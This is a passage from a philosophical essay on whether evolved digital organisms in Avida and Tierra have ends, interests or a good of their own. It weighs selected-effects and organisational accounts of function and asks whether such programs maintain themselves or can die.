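His question is harder to answer for a single avidian, because an avidian has no fixed location in the machine. Between two instructions, the operating system could move an avidian's genome and the contents of its virtual processor to new memory addresses and erase the originals. The researchers would notice nothing, because the avidian would keep its merit and its cell on the grid and carry on with its next instruction.

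If an avidian were a piece of hardware, moving its program to different hardware would either replace all its matter at once or kill it and leave a replica. Animals also replace their matter, but gradually, while their metabolism keeps running. The avidian's information survives the move, but it cannot be what makes the avidian a particular individual. Many avidians are exact copies of their parents, and when a newborn overwrites one of them, that avidian is gone even though its relatives still carry the same information.

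An individual avidian seems better understood as a process than as the piece of hardware Olson favoured. When it moves to new addresses, its half-finished copy and the numbers in its registers move too, so the same process continues there, much as a wave continues through different water. The statement "this avidian needs CPU time" can then refer to that process. But being a process is not enough to make something capable of being harmed, since a fire is also a process and putting it out does not harm it.

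### Talbott and Adami on missing bodies

Steve Talbott attacked digital-organism research in "Ghosts in the Evolutionary Machinery", a 2007 essay in The New Atlantis. His main complaint was that the organisms have no bodies. A running program's path through memory and registers is almost impossible to trace, and anyone who did trace it would find no connected piece of matter to call an organism. He added that we could write the same data on a blackboard and work through the computation by hand, and nobody would claim to have learned anything about the evolution of chalk.

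Adami, one of the scientists Talbott had criticised, replied in *The Logic of Science*, a letter the magazine printed in 2008. He wrote that his field studies the process of evolution, for which "bodies are optional". The information that evolves must be real, meaning that something physical stores it, but nucleic acids, crayon marks and voltages all qualify. He considered the ones and zeros of a digital genome as real as computer viruses. He also pointed to successful predictions, such as the "survival of the flattest" effect that his group reported in digital organisms in 2001. At high mutation rates, slow copiers that tolerate mutations can beat faster ones that don't. Other researchers soon found the same effect in viroids and viruses.

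Talbott answered that "computer virus" does refer to something in physical machines, but that anyone explaining how these viruses evolve must specify what is evolving, which could be the skill of the people who write them or the antivirus software. He also complained that the settings in digital-evolution software don't correspond to anything biologists have measured in living things.

Adami has the better argument about evolution. If a person copied strings of chalk marks with occasional errors, and some strings took over the blackboard because of what they led the person to do, the strings would evolve, with the person doing the processor's job. Adami's predictions are weaker evidence that digital organisms are real, since weather models also predict well without producing weather. His letter doesn't establish, or try to establish, that any individual program is an organism. Talbott goes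 too far when he denies that the digital organism is physical at all, because some physical state of the machine stores its genome at every moment. But an avidian lacks a body that its own activity builds and maintains, as a cell's metabolism builds and maintains the cell.

### Whether the life is only in the interpretation

The cognitive scientist Harnad (1993) argued in *Artificial Life* that a purely computational organism is a set of symbols that people can interpret as if it were alive, and that it is "no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot". A simulation of the solar system could predict the position of every planet far into the future, but it would contain only symbols that astronomers know how to read, with no mass or gravity.

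Having a physical body would not answer this objection. A book about elephants is made of paper and ink, but it contains only sentences that a reader understands as being about elephants. Harnad accepted that people might make living things from radically different materials, and ruled out only things that consist entirely of computation.

In a pub in Flanders, Langton asked Harnad to imagine a computer simulating the early biosphere so well that evolution in it eventually produced the two of them, having that same conversation. Harnad granted that every property of the real scene could have a counterpart in the simulation, but denied that anything in it would be alive, because the counterparts would match the real properties only under an interpretation.

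This argument is persuasive about Langton's imaginary biosphere, which simulates particular things that exist elsewhere, but less persuasive about Avida. Nothing in the simulated solar system orbits anything unless we interpret parts of it as planets. But the sequences in Avida cause similar sequences to form, and those that do so faster become more common, whether or not anyone interprets them as genomes or organisms.

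A critic could reply that "copy" is itself an interpretation, since a computer contains only voltages. The philosopher John Searle held that a program's syntax, meaning which symbols it contains and how they combine, exists only relative to an observer. Thompson (1997) answered him in *Symbol Grounding* with an example from genetics. Three letters of DNA specify a particular amino acid because of how molecules in the cell interact, and did so long before there were biochemists. Likewise, a string of bits is a copy instruction in Avida because the machine copies something when it reaches that string.

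Rennard reports a more general worry that, with enough ingenuity, we could match the states of any physical system to the steps of any computation. By that standard, a wall would be running Avida. But Lenski and colleagues could replace one instruction in a program with a blank and test whether the program still performed the logic function EQU. If someone had merely interpreted a wall as running the program, changing part of the wall would not give such reliable results.

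Howard Pattee and Claus Emmeche raise other doubts, though neither was simply an opponent of strong artificial life. Olson quotes a 1989 passage in which Pattee takes seriously the idea of organisms in a symbolic environment, and lists Emmeche among the defenders. *The Physics of Symbols* (Pattee 2001) classes Tierra among the "physics-free" models. Pattee argues that such models cannot explain what distinguishes living matter from lifeless matter, because they leave out the laws that govern both. This is a fair objection to Tierra as an explanation of life, but Tierra's programs could still be alive, since being alive doesn't require explaining life.

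Emmeche distinguished following a rule, as a computer does when it consults its program, from behaving in accordance with laws, as natural systems do. This distinction is hard to apply to Avida, because its interpreter looks up what each instruction means, but the transistors running the interpreter only behave in accordance with the laws of physics, as a stomach does.

### Which needs are real and which are labels

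These arguments allow a middle position, in which the copying and the competition for processor time are real, while "food" and "energy" are labels taken from biology. TeachEngineering's *Discussion Questions to Consider* states it briefly, calling Avida "an instance of evolution in a modeled environment". Ray's wording also fits this position, since he insisted that the evolution in Tierra was real but called CPU time "the analog of the energy resource".

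"Energy" is a useful label for processor time because programs depend on it and compete for it. But it is only a label, since the outcome depends on each program's share of processor time, not the total. If the computer ran at half speed, every avidian would take twice as long in real time to copy itself, but the experiment would end with the same programs. By contrast, many plants in a forest would die if it got half as much light.

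The word "food" applies more loosely. In Discover, Zimmer compared a program that takes in two numbers and puts out their sum to a cherry tree that takes in water and carbon dioxide and puts out wood and fruit. Talbott objected that the two cases share little more than the words "in" and "out". He was right that they differ in an important way, because a program, unlike a tree, does not build itself out of what it takes in.

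A later version of Avida made the numbers more like food by limiting the supply for each task, so that programs gained less from a supply as they used it faster. When supplies were low, one type of program survived. At intermediate levels, three or four types coexisted, each specialising in one or a few tasks. When numbers were abundant, a single type took over. Ofria also repeated the EQU experiment with limited supplies. EQU evolved in every trial, compared with 23 of 50 before, and took a fifth of the time.

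In these experiments the numbers were a scarce resource, and their scarcity affected which programs multiplied. A functionalist might say that this is enough to make the numbers food. That depends on which role of food we have in mind, because the numbers affect reproduction but don't supply material for growth or repair.

On the middle position, the common statements about what avidians need fare differently:

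- "An avidian needs processor time in order to replicate" is literally true, because the copying is a real process.

- "An avidian needs energy" is true if "energy" means processor time. The computer needs electricity, but the program does not take it in and use it to build or repair itself.

- "An avidian needs food" is false if it means that the program must have numbers to copy itself. It may need them to earn a reward, and so to keep up with competitors that earn one.

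- "An avidian is harmed if it gets no processor time" remains undecided. Unlike the storm in a weather model, the avidian is really there, so there is something that could be harmed. But strings of chalk marks could also copy and compete, with a person's help, and few people would think that wiping the blackboard harmed them. Some further fact about the avidian would have to make the end of its copying bad for it.

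## Whether selection gives evolved programs ends of their own

Some philosophers think that a maple's history of selection gives it ends, and that whatever promotes those ends is good for the tree. An evolved avidian has a history of selection that is just as real and much better recorded. It has a copying loop because that loop helped its ancestors reproduce. If these philosophers are right about the maple, their view seems to apply to the avidian too.

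### Selected effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. *Against etiological function accounts of interests* (McShane 2019) quotes an account of this difference that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973. On Wright's account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Thumping is a result of having a heart, but no animal has a heart because hearts thump.

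Wright wanted his account to cover artefacts too. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which manufacturers put on cars because wipers remove water. Animals likewise have hearts because hearts pump blood, but the explanation there has to be natural selection rather than a manufacturer's choice. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into the selected-effects theory, on which a trait's function is, roughly, the contribution for which past selection preserved it. The theory allows for malfunction. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did.

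An avidian's copying loop contains an instruction that copies the genome into the offspring's memory. Whenever a mutation destroyed this instruction in a relative of the avidian's ancestors, the mutant left no offspring. The instruction is therefore present because it copies, and copying is its selected effect. If a mutation breaks the loop, the rest of the loop still has the function of copying but fails to perform it. An instruction that spread only because it shared a genome with a useful one has no selected effect.

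Code can also acquire a function it did not start with. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, female turtles dig nests with their flippers, which helps to explain why turtles still have them. Digging therefore counts as a function of flippers, even if it sounds odd to say that nature designed them for it. Similarly, the first program to perform EQU, the hardest logic task in Lenski and colleagues' experiment, reused 22 instructions that also served simpler tasks. Once its descendants had spread because they performed EQU, performing EQU was a function of that code too.

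Biologists usually have to infer evolutionary histories from fossils and living relatives. In Avida, Lenski and colleagues could trace a whole line of descent and test what an instruction did by replacing it with a blank one. So claims about selected effects are probably more secure in Avida than anywhere in nature.

### Basl and Sandler's argument

The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler used selected effects to argue that organisms without feelings have a good of their own, meaning that things can be good or bad for them whatever anyone else wants. Their argument runs as follows:

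1. Selection favoured the parts and processes of nonsentient organisms because of what these did for the organisms' ancestors.
2. If a thing's parts and processes have a history of this kind, the thing has ends.
3. If a thing has ends, it has a good of its own, and the ends determine what that good is.
4. So nonsentient organisms have a good of their own.

Evolutionary biology supports the claim about history. The step from history to ends relies on the idea that if pumping explains why the heart is there, then the heart is there *in order to* pump. The step from having ends to having a good relies on the intuition that achieving an end is good for whatever has it. On this account, acid rain is bad for a maple because it interferes with the tree's ends.

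Basl gave a more exact version in his 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*. According to Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, it has two parts. Something is good for a nonsentient organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one. The organism's ends are whatever selection favoured in the population it descends from, as long as the selection was between individual organisms. Basl added this condition to avoid a dispute about whether a whole organism shares the ends of its parts. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, he calls the resulting interests "teleo interests", as opposed to psychological interests, which depend on mental capacities.

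Basl and Sandler's reasoning also applies to tools. A chef's knife has a curved blade because the curve lets it rock, and a thermostat has a sensor because someone wanted to regulate a room's temperature. If people's choices count as selection, knives and thermostats have ends and therefore a good of their own. Critics such as Joel Feinberg treated this consequence as a refutation, and philosophers now call it the problem of scope.

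Basl and Sandler looked for a difference between organisms and tools that would rule out tools having a good of their own. They thought that appealing to the fact that organisms are alive begs the question unless someone explains why life matters here. They also could not draw the line at responding to damage and change, because a computer runs its fan faster when it heats up and quarantines infected files. They eventually accepted that artefacts have a good of their own. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, a review of Basl's book, Dunnington reports that Basl extends this to corkscrews and denies that such a good has any moral weight, which is a separate question.

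Anyone who accepts that a corkscrew has needs should accept that an avidian does too. But few people who ask whether a program has needs want to know whether it is on a par with a corkscrew, so the avidian would have to have a stronger claim to having needs than a corkscrew has.

### Why evolved programs fit the definition better than tools do

A designer chooses a knife's parts, but it is unclear how choices give a tool its ends. Someone who props a door open with a laptop intends it to hold the door and acts on that intention, but holding doors does not become the laptop's function. Basl concedes in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that nobody has a well-developed account of which intentions and actions are enough to give a tool a function.

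An evolved avidian's copying loop raises no such difficulty, because natural selection kept it there and no person chose which programs reproduced. It meets Basl's definition because there was selection for copying among individuals in the ancestral population. A critic could reply that the definition covers only organisms and that an avidian may not be one, but as Moosavi notes, there is no reason to think that Basl's account would apply differently to other things with a selection history. Basl also says that designers can generate ends by setting up selection in computer simulations, which he mentions alongside animal breeding.

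Evolved programs also avoid a problem that McShane raises about tools. Suppose someone builds a car with a button that blows it up, after a delay that lets the driver escape. The button's purpose is to blow up the car, so on Basl's account the explosion promotes one of the car's ends and is good for it. That is hard to believe, since a designer can surely give something a feature that is meant to harm it.

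A programmer could likewise write an avidian with an instruction that broke its own copying loop. Evolution would not have kept such an instruction, because programs that executed it would have left fewer offspring. Even Skipper's lethal instruction helped only programs that got others to execute it. Selected ends therefore cannot diverge as far as designed ones from what keeps a lineage going. They can still diverge from what keeps an individual going, because selection favors programs that copy themselves more, whether or not they survive longer.

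### Three identical programs

Three avidians with different origins could have the same 50 instructions and run in identical grids. A researcher wrote the first. The second evolved, and its genome happened to mutate back to match the hand-written one. The third was generated at random and matches the other two by luck. All three would copy themselves in the same number of steps and respond in the same way to everything that happens to them.

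On Basl's account, the evolved, hand-written and random programs differ in what is good for them. The evolved program has copying as an end because of its ancestors. The hand-written program gets its end from its author, but it is less clear what that end is. Lenski and colleagues wrote their ancestral program to copy itself, but they did so to start an experiment on complex features, so perhaps that was its end. The random program has no ends, and nothing is good or bad for it.

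Basl accepts this kind of result. He imagines tossing gears and other parts over his shoulder and having them land by chance in the arrangement of a working clock. He thinks the object is not a clock and does not have the end of telling time, so failing to wind it does not frustrate any end. He also cites Neander's example of winged lions that pop into existence. Neander argued that we couldn't say what their wings were for without knowing something about their history of selection.

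Basl and Sandler granted that, intuitively, identical things in identical surroundings have the same good. They replied that without selection we could not explain why acid rain is bad for a maple, and that we are more confident about the maple than about chance duplicates. This reply is weaker for digital organisms. Hardly anyone is confident that things can be bad for an avidian, so there is less reason to accept the odd result that identical things can have different goods.

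The random program is also a more realistic case than the winged lion. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran soups of random strings in which self-copiers appeared that nobody had written. The first self-copier in a soup had no self-copying ancestors, so on Basl's definition it did not have copying as an end. But its copies spread because they copied themselves, and after some generations there had been selection for copying. A late descendant could be identical to the first self-copier, byte for byte, and exist alongside it in the same soup. Copying would then be good for the descendant but not for the original, even though stopping would have the same effect on both.

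A forward-looking theory of function would treat all three avidians alike. McShane discusses one such theory, by John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, in which a part's function is whatever it does that raises the organism's propensity to survive and reproduce. In Avida, a researcher could estimate that propensity from the program's growth rate, without knowing where the program came from. But McShane objects that the theory makes reproductive success the only measure of how well an organism is doing. A plant probably does not do well by putting all its energy into seeds and dying in a drought.

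In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen argues that something can have functions without a history of selection. The example is Eve, a living cell that scientists will one day build from lifeless molecules. Some part of Eve takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair. Eve has no ancestors, but it would die without that part, so Nguyen concludes that the part has a biological function.

Nguyen adds another case to argue that the function of Eve's metabolism does not come from the scientists' intentions. A scientist, Alice, hits her head and afterwards confuses the part that runs the metabolism with the part that stores information. She still remembers how to put the molecules together, and she builds an exact duplicate of Eve. The duplicate's metabolism has the same function as Eve's, although Alice intended that part to do something else.

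This is convincing for the cell, largely because the cell would die without the part. It is less convincing for the hand-written avidian or the random one, because either could lose its copying loop and keep running until another program overwrote it.

### Whether a program's ends are borrowed from people

Paul Taylor held that plants have a good of their own and machines do not. According to Moosavi, his reason was that a machine's goals are "derivative", while those of a living thing are "original". Gary Varner based the distinction on natural selection, which shapes organisms but not tools. Moosavi objects that Varner never explained why this difference matters. Varner's criterion would also exclude living things that scientists build from scratch. Basl discusses Arto, an imaginary artificial organism that can only sustain itself and reproduce. Arto presumably has an interest in its membrane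 continuing to filter what enters, but on Varner's view it has no such interest.

Under Varner's distinction, an avidian would have an interest in copying itself but none in performing EQU, even though performing EQU lets it copy itself faster. Nobody decides which avidians are good enough at copying, just as nobody decides this for wild bacteria. But the experimenters decide which calculations are rewarded with processor time, much as a breeder decides which dogs to mate.

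Basl and Sandler distinguished two senses of "derivative". A thing's ends are *explanatorily derivative* if we can't explain them without mentioning someone else's ends or intentions. They are *use-derivative* if the thing exists only because it serves someone else's purposes.

The EQU code is explanatorily derivative, because we cannot explain why it spread without mentioning the people who put EQU on the list. Basl and Sandler would reply that where a goal comes from does not determine whose goal it is. If parents shaped a child to want to be a musician, the ambition would still be the child's. But the ambition is the child's because the child wants it, and an avidian wants nothing, so the comparison gives little support to the claim that an avidian has goals of its own.

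Their example of poison ivy is a closer comparison. We can't explain why the plant secretes toxins without mentioning the animals that would otherwise eat it, but protecting itself is still the ivy's own end. The list of rewards plays the same role for an avidian as those animals do for the ivy, because it is part of the environment and affects which variants multiply. Selection works the same way afterwards even though people chose the list.

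Researchers run Avida to learn about evolution. Basl and Sandler pointed out that a broken leg is bad for a sheepdog even though breeders made sheepdogs for herding, and that alkaline soil is bad for a blueberry bush even though growers bred the bushes for their fruit. These examples show that being made for a purpose doesn't take away a good that a thing has on other grounds, but not that an avidian has any such grounds. Dogs feel pain, and most people who think soil can be bad for a bush think so because the bush is alive.

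Still, nobody uses an avidian as people use a knife. Avida already has the correct answer whenever a program performs EQU, so the output has no use. The researchers wanted to know whether EQU would evolve and did not care which program performed it. In Tierra, the hyper-parasites served no purpose of Ray's when they took over the parasites' processors.

McShane uses a kind of isolation test to explain what it could mean for a good to be a thing's *own*. The test is whether anything would still be good for the thing if everyone else's interests and preferences were taken away. A car seems to fail, though Basl and Sandler thought that rust would be bad for cars even after humans had died out. McShane doubts that the test is fair to living things that depend on one another. For example, some soils are bad for trees only because they are bad for the microbes around the roots that supply the trees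 with nitrogen.

Suppose the researchers leave Avida running and never come back. Programs that copy faster will still displace the others, and their code will still be there because of what it did for their ancestors. If these programs have ends at all, those ends don't depend on people continuing to want anything. The objection that a program's ends are borrowed from people is therefore weak against evolved programs, but it is harder to show that they have ends in the first place.

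### Selection without ends

Christopher Boorse attacked Wright's account in 1976 with the example of a leaking hose. A scientist notices that a hose carrying chlorine to a laser has broken, but passes out from the gas before repairing it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the break causes the release. By Wright's conditions, the function of the break is to release gas.

Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, gave an example that involves no people. As Moosavi describes it, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The stick stays because it creates the backwash, but nobody would say it is there in order to create one.

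Basl and Sandler replied to Boorse that releasing gas explains why the break persists but not why it came to exist. The same reply answers the stick example. In evolution, by contrast, a trait exists in a new individual because of what it did in earlier ones. Avidians meet this condition, since each new program has its own copying loop, which exists because earlier loops worked.

But Bedau's other example, the crystals that form clay, also passes. These crystals can replicate, and Bedau argued that a population of them can meet the conditions for natural selection. Nguyen describes the case as a lifeless world in which crystals evolve and nothing happens for the sake of anything else. If that description is right, a thing can have a real history of selection without having ends.

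An avidian is far more complicated than a clay crystal, with stretches of code that do different jobs and depend on one another. That may matter, but Basl's definition does not mention complexity, and anyone who added it would have to explain why having more parts would give something ends. Nguyen considers restricting functions to parts of living things instead. Whether an avidian has ends would then depend on whether it is alive, which is no easier to settle. That restriction might not even exclude the crystals, because Bedau later defended an account of life on which, as Nguyen notes, they count as alive.

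Someone who favors Basl's definition could consistently accept that the crystals have ends. But the intuition that achieving an end is good for the thing that has it came from cases like people and maples. If a clay crystal can have an end, having one requires very little, and it is no longer obvious that achieving it does the crystal any good.

### Who benefits

Even when something has a genuine end, achieving it may benefit something else. A heart has the end of pumping blood, but Moosavi points out that this benefits the animal, not the heart. Pumping does help keep the heart itself alive, but Moosavi thinks it is a further question whether that benefits the heart. Similarly, an exercise routine has the purpose of making someone fitter, but the routine gains nothing when it works.

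An avidian might serve its lineage as a heart serves an animal. Copying adds members to the lineage but does not benefit the program that copies itself, which may be overwritten by its own offspring. Basl's requirement that selection act on individuals does not resolve this doubt, because individuals could compete without being the ones that benefit. The same doubt applies to bacteria, since a bacterium's offspring compete with its relatives for food, so it is not a particular weakness of the case for programs.

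McShane's main objection is that selection reflects past conditions. A plant's ancestors might have lived in a warm, wet climate, where losing a lot of water through their leaf pores kept them cool. If the climate then turns cool and dry, the pores still have the function of releasing a lot of water, but releasing it may now kill the plant. McShane concludes that an organism need not benefit from doing what helped its ancestors.

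An experimenter could produce the same situation in Avida by taking EQU off the list of rewards. A program that had evolved to perform EQU would keep spending extra steps on it, and mutants that had stopped would outcompete it. On Basl's definition, performing EQU would still be one of the program's ends because selection favored it among the program's ancestors, and whatever helps the program perform it would, to that extent, be good for the program.

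Basl answers that ends are nested. The plant's pores are for releasing a lot of water, for releasing an amount that suits the surroundings, and for helping the plant survive and reproduce. All three descriptions are correct, and he leaves open which should take priority. McShane replies that an account of interests would have to give priority to the most general ends. For an avidian, the most general end would probably be copying, and EQU would be good for the program only while it sped up copying.

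McShane also argues that on such accounts a new trait can never be in an organism's interest, because no ancestor had it. Performing EQU, for example, could not have been in the interest of the first program that did it. But this objection does not seem to apply to Basl's definition as Moosavi quotes it, which counts anything that promotes one of the program's ends as good for it, whether or not an ancestor did it. Copying was already one of the program's ends, and performing EQU sped up copying, so by that definition it was good for the first program that did it.

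The objection about history still applies after this correction. What happened to a program's ancestors explains why it has its code. But something harms a program only if it makes a difference to the program now or later, and the example of the three identical avidians shows that a different past may make no such difference.

### Starting from value

Moosavi objects that Basl tries to derive a fact about what is good from facts about causes. If something exists today because its ancestors performed a certain task, it doesn't follow that performing the task is good for anyone, unless we already assume that its existence is good. Moosavi argues that the organisational theory, which defines functions as contributions to a system's self-maintenance, has the same gap.

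The alternative is to assume value from the start. Bedau and Peter McLaughlin hold that when we call something a function, we already assume that it leads to something good for someone. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. Both tend towards some state, but only the woodpecker has a goal, and on his view the difference has to do with value.

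Moosavi builds a new argument on this. Living things have parts with functions, and every function requires a beneficiary. Some of an organism's functions do not depend on benefits to anything outside it, so the organism itself must be the beneficiary and therefore have a good of its own.

Tools are excluded because their functions depend on us. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but carrying people is its function only because of our purposes. It does not matter whether we built the car. An identical object that popped into existence in a world without people could do everything a car does, but it would not be *supposed* to do any of it. Breeders gave Merino sheep wool that suits the textile trade, so the wool has the function of making textiles because of us. The sheep's heart and legs, by contrast, would have their functions without us.

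Moosavi does not discuss digital organisms, but the argument appears to extend to some of them. In Tierra, a hyper-parasite has code that takes over a parasite's processor, and it is natural to say that this is what the code is for. If someone must benefit, the hyper-parasite is the obvious candidate, though its lineage is another. Ray had no stake in which program won, and the parasite certainly does not benefit.

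Moosavi might not welcome this result. Moosavi's *Will intelligent machines become moral patients?* (2023) argues that intelligent machines, like traditional artefacts, lack a good of their own, and that machine learning does not change this. Someone who takes that view of digital organisms can easily resist the argument, because biologists who say what a piece of code is for may mean only that earlier programs spread because their code did that. Many philosophers accept that biologists use more than one notion of function, and this one does not presuppose that anybody benefits.

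Moosavi acknowledges that the argument cannot establish on its own which things have interests. It shows what we are committed to if we already believe that something's parts have functions in the value-laden sense. Many people believe this about a maple, but whether to believe it about an avidian is in dispute, and the argument can't settle that.

### What a defender has to add

Suppose we know that selection kept an avidian's copying loop because it copied. Before anyone can conclude that copying is good for the avidian, they have to defend three more claims:

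- Copying is an end, and not just an effect that explains why the loop is there. The defender has to name something that avidians have and clay crystals lack, or accept that the crystals have ends too.

- The program itself is the beneficiary. If copying benefits only the lineage, or benefits nobody, the program has no more of an interest in it than a heart has in pumping.

- Copying makes things go better for this program in its present circumstances. That it helped the program's ancestors in theirs is not enough.

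The history of selection does not establish any of these claims. A defender could make them all true by defining "good for a program" to mean "promotes what selection favoured in its ancestors". Researchers could then test by experiment whether something was good for an avidian, and they could do the same for clay crystals.

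## Whether evolved programs maintain themselves and have anything to lose

A bacterium has to keep rebuilding its membrane, which holds the cell's contents together and lets nutrients in. The proteins that rebuild the membrane wear out too, and the bacterium has to replace them using material and energy that come in through the membrane. If it stops, its contents leak away, including the machinery that could have repaired the leak. Some philosophers think nutrients are good for the bacterium because it needs them to maintain itself in this way. That need doesn't depend on what the bacterium's ancestors did, so if these philosophers are right, avidians with identical code have the same needs whatever their pasts. The question is then whether an avidian does anything comparable.

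### From metabolism to precariousness

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early version of this view in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone persists by keeping the same matter, but an organism has to keep replacing its matter. Jonas concluded that an organism doesn't depend on any particular matter but always needs new matter. He also thought that even the simplest organisms have some inward concern for their own existence. That claim is much more controversial, and someone can accept his account of metabolism without it.

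In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that carry out those processes (Bich 2024, *Biological Organization*). Matter and energy flow through the network, but its components produce one another. A car factory isn't autopoietic because it makes cars rather than the parts of the factory.

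A system either is autopoietic or isn't, so autopoiesis doesn't explain how things can go badly for an organism that is still alive. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed adding adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and act to reverse the drift. A bacterium that swims towards richer food before it starves is adaptive in this sense.

Di Paolo and Evan Thompson also required precariousness. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) defines their condition to mean that the entire system cannot exist if any of the relations that enable its processes ceases to hold. This is too strict if read literally, since people survive losing their sight. A looser definition is enough here, in which a precarious system falls apart unless it keeps acting to prevent this, and nothing else will prevent it on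 the system's behalf.

### Norms from present organisation

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, developed these ideas into a theory of function. A trait has a function in a self-maintaining system if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
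3. The system produces various structures, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. Its pumping keeps the animal alive, the animal keeps renewing the heart, and other organs do other jobs. So the heart is there partly because it pumps, as Larry Wright's account of function requires, but the explanation concerns the animal's own heart, not its ancestors' hearts.

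Mossio and colleagues argue that the same circle provides a norm, because the conditions for a system's existence set a standard for what it does. If the heart stopped pumping, the animal would die and the heart would soon be gone too, so on their account a heart that fails to pump falls short of that standard. Food and oxygen also help maintain the animal, but the animal doesn't make them, so they are useful to it without having functions in it.

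The organisational theory and the selected-effects theory differ on some traits. If a trait spread because of something it no longer does, it still has that function under the selected-effects theory but has lost it under the organisational theory. A new trait can have an organisational function in the first organism that carries it.

Bich describes the circle more exactly in terms of constraints, which are structures that channel a process without being altered by it while the process runs. A pipe constrains water flowing from a pond to a tank, and an enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up. Living systems make many of their own constraints, and these depend on one another. In Bich's abstract example, constraint C2 is necessary for producing C4, C4 for C3, and C3 for C2, and over time each would disappear without the others.

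In *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, Sune Holm (2012) used the organisational theory to propose that a nonsentient organism has an interest in something if and only if that thing contributes to the organism's self-maintenance. On this definition, unlike Varner's, the imaginary artificial organism Arto has an interest in its membrane's filtering. Arto has no evolutionary past, but it produces the membrane itself, and if damage stops the membrane from filtering, Arto can no longer repair it. A biologist could discover this interest just by watching how Arto works.

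Holm also mentions oncomice, which carry a gene that people selected because it causes cancer. If selection determines what a part is supposed to do, the gene is supposed to cause cancer, which is not in the mouse's interest. Holm avoids this conflict by judging parts only on what they do for the whole organism. An avidian's copying loop creates a similar conflict because the offspring it produces may replace the parent.

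### Checking an avidian

The copying loop, which has the strongest claim to a function of any part of an avidian, fails the first condition because a program that loses it keeps the rest of its code intact, though it has no offspring. The code for logic tasks also fails. It gives the program more processor time, which makes the program run faster but not last longer.

The second condition concerns where the parts come from. An avidian's parent copied its code, and Avida supplied its processor. The program then executes its instructions repeatedly, but executing them does not renew them. In Bich's terms, the parent's copying loop is a constraint that produces the offspring's loop, which produces the next one. None of these loops helps produce an earlier one, whereas the constraints in a cell produce one another.

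Of the conditions, an avidian comes closest to meeting the third. It has separate stretches of code that do different jobs and depend on one another, as Lenski and colleagues showed by replacing instructions with blanks, but none of those jobs is to maintain the avidian.

An avidian doesn't need to maintain itself because the software and hardware do that for it. Tim Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, points out that the designers of Tierra and Avida built robustness into the system by denying programs write access to one another's memory. At the hardware level, the main memory chips in most computers lose their contents within a fraction of a second unless circuits keep refreshing them. An avidian's physical basis is therefore very fragile, but the circuits refresh it whether the program is copying itself, calculating or doing nothing.

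Living organisms have to work to maintain their order, which tends to break down under the second law of thermodynamics. Taylor observes that digital organisms don't immediately face this problem unless someone builds entropy into their world. Tierra does so to a small degree by flipping random bits in memory. Ray's ancestor program has no code for repairing this damage, but its lineage survives because programs copy themselves before they break.

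A direct test of precariousness is to stop a thing's activity while everything around it carries on. If the metabolism of a growing bacterium stops in a warm dish, the cell breaks down. Even bacterial spores, which Bich treats as an extreme case, shut down only partially. An avidian that gets no processor time stays intact until a newborn overwrites it, and running programs can be overwritten in the same way.

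An avidian that stopped running would be slightly safer than one that kept going, because it would produce no offspring that could replace it and would never reach an age limit, which counts executed instructions. A bacterium, by contrast, has to stay active to put off death.

### Pausing, copying and restoring

Researchers can save a whole Avida run to disk and restart it a year later, and each program will carry on with its next instruction. This doesn't show that an avidian has nothing to lose by stopping, because pausing the run also halts its competitors. Laboratories can likewise freeze bacteria for years and then revive them, but freezing halts decay along with metabolism. Neither case shows what happens when only the organism's own activity stops.

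Gershenson (2018), in *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, asks whether a living system has died at all if we can create it again with the same organisation. He suggests that if life is a process, death is the irreversible end of that process. He adapts a thought experiment of Stuart Kauffman's in which an organism is put in a blender, which keeps all its molecules but destroys its organisation. When a digital organism dies, the physical change is in the memory that encoded it. Its organisation is much easier to preserve than an animal's because people can back up everything, including what it acquired during its lifetime, whereas a cloned animal may develop differently from the original.

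Suppose a newborn overwrites an avidian, but the researchers have a file that records the avidian's exact state a moment earlier. If they restore the avidian from the file, its end was reversible, so by this definition it had not died. If they lose the file before using it, the end becomes irreversible, and it is unclear whether the avidian died when the newborn overwrote it or when the file was lost. The researchers could also restore the avidian into two cells. Both copies would continue the same process from the same point, so they would have equal claims to be the original.

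Gershenson lists several definitions of life and describes what death would be under each. If life is computation, death is the end of that computation. If life is self-production, death is the loss of the ability to produce oneself. Avidians never had that ability, so they can't die in this second sense.

The backup doesn't show, though, that an avidian has no stake in its survival, because a backup only makes a loss avoidable or reversible. If doctors could restore people from backups, anyone without one would still have as much to lose as people do now. The fact that an idle avidian stays intact is better evidence that it has no stake, because it concerns whether the program's own activity helps it survive.

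### What "metabolism" would have to mean

Researchers often say that avidians have a metabolism, but whether this is true depends on which of three senses of the word they mean. Margaret Boden distinguished these senses in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999) to decide whether virtual creatures could be alive.

In the weakest sense, having a metabolism means depending on energy, as even a street lamp does. Virtual creatures have a metabolism in this sense because they exist physically in a computer's electronics, which need power.

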